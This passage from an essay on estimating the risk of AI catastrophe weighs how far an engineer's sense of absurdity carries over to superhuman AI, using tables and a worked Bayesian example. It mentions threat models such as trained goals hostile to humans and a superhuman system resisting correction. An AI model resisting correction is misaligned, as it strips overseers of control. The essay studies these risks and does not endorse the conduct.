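| Effects of competition | Rivalry among companies and countries | AI systems might replace the people making decisions | Moderate |
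| An AI's motives | People, animals and current AI systems | Training might produce goals unlike any of theirs | Large |
| An AI's methods | Human experts and narrow AI programs | People might be unable to think of what it would do | Very large |
| The final outcome | Past technologies and unequal contests | It depends on motives and on who has the advantage | Large |

An AI can't break the laws of physics, so the engineer can be almost certain that none will send a signal faster than light. She should be less sure about which physically possible things are impractical, because she judges that by what human engineers have managed.

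Her experience with companies is also useful. If companies cut corners when they race to sell cars or software, they may well do the same with AI, however strange the product. This judgment gets less reliable if AI systems come to run the companies.

People usually understand each other's motives by assuming that others are somewhat like them, which may not work for a trained system. Research on training could help people understand the system's motives. Its methods are even harder to predict, because anyone who could foresee everything it would do to solve a problem could solve the problem equally well.

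The final outcome can be easier to predict than the methods, as in chess, but predicting the outcome with superhuman AI depends on judging the AI's motives.

This ranking is also a judgment, so a weaker version of the worry about self-undermining applies to it. Researchers could test part of the ranking by asking forecasters to predict how new AI models will behave and recording how their accuracy changes as the models become less like familiar ones. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters did worse than AI experts at predicting results on AI benchmarks, which suggests that a good record on geopolitics carries over only partly. But no such test could include a superhuman system before one existed, and accuracy might fall much faster for superhuman systems.

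### What is left of the Moorean dismissal

The engineer rejected the argument for catastrophe because she found its conclusion absurd. Under the graded argument, the strength of that reason depends on whether her sense of what is absurd carries over from familiar cases to superhuman AI.

Suppose that with familiar claims, she finds 95% of the false ones absurd and 5% of the true ones. Suppose also that if her skill doesn't carry over to superhuman AI, a claim has a 50% chance of seeming absurd to her whether or not it is true. If her other evidence supports a 10% credence in catastrophe, the feeling moves her as follows:

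| Chance that her skill carries over | Strength of the feeling as evidence against catastrophe | Her new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19 to 1 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 9.5 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.6 to 1 | 4% |
| 10% | 1.2 to 1 | 8.5% |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 10% |

To reach 1%, she has to be about 93% sure that her skill carries over. It is hard to see what could make her that sure about the final outcome, which depends on the motives of a system unlike any she has known. So the graded argument still counts against her dismissal, even though it gives the feeling some weight. If her other evidence already supported 1%, she wouldn't need the feeling.

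She can still make a Moorean shift when the belief she is surer of comes from relevant experience. If someone's story of catastrophe requires an AI to send signals faster than light, she can reject it before finding the faulty step. She can also reject an argument for safety that concludes no company will ever cut a corner to get ahead of a rival. But rejecting one story or argument leaves open other routes to catastrophe or safety.

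### What happens to the symmetry

The graded argument applies equally to the engineer's sense of the absurd and her colleague's dread, because both are feelings about the final outcome and equally far from any tested case. To use his dread to move from 10% to near-certainty, he too would have to be very sure that it carried over to this untested case.

The two sides are no longer symmetrical when they rely on different judgments. Someone who predicts that companies will race to build more capable systems, and will test them too little, can point to experience with competition. That experience helps much less with predicting motives, such as whether training will give those systems goals hostile to humans. The graded argument therefore supports the early steps of the case for catastrophe better than the later ones.

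People who expect safety are in a similar position. Developers' record of fixing earlier models is a better reason for confidence in next year's model than in a superhuman system that could resist correction.

The graded argument counts against both extreme estimates. To justify MIRI's 95 to 99%, the colleague needs near-certainty about an AI's motives. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.01% because it sounds absurd needs almost as much confidence in a feeling about the outcome. Between these extremes, the argument can favor alarm or reassurance, depending on the question and on what people learn. For example, if researchers found a reliable way to check an AI system's motives, judgments about motives would lose much less reliability, and the results could support either side.
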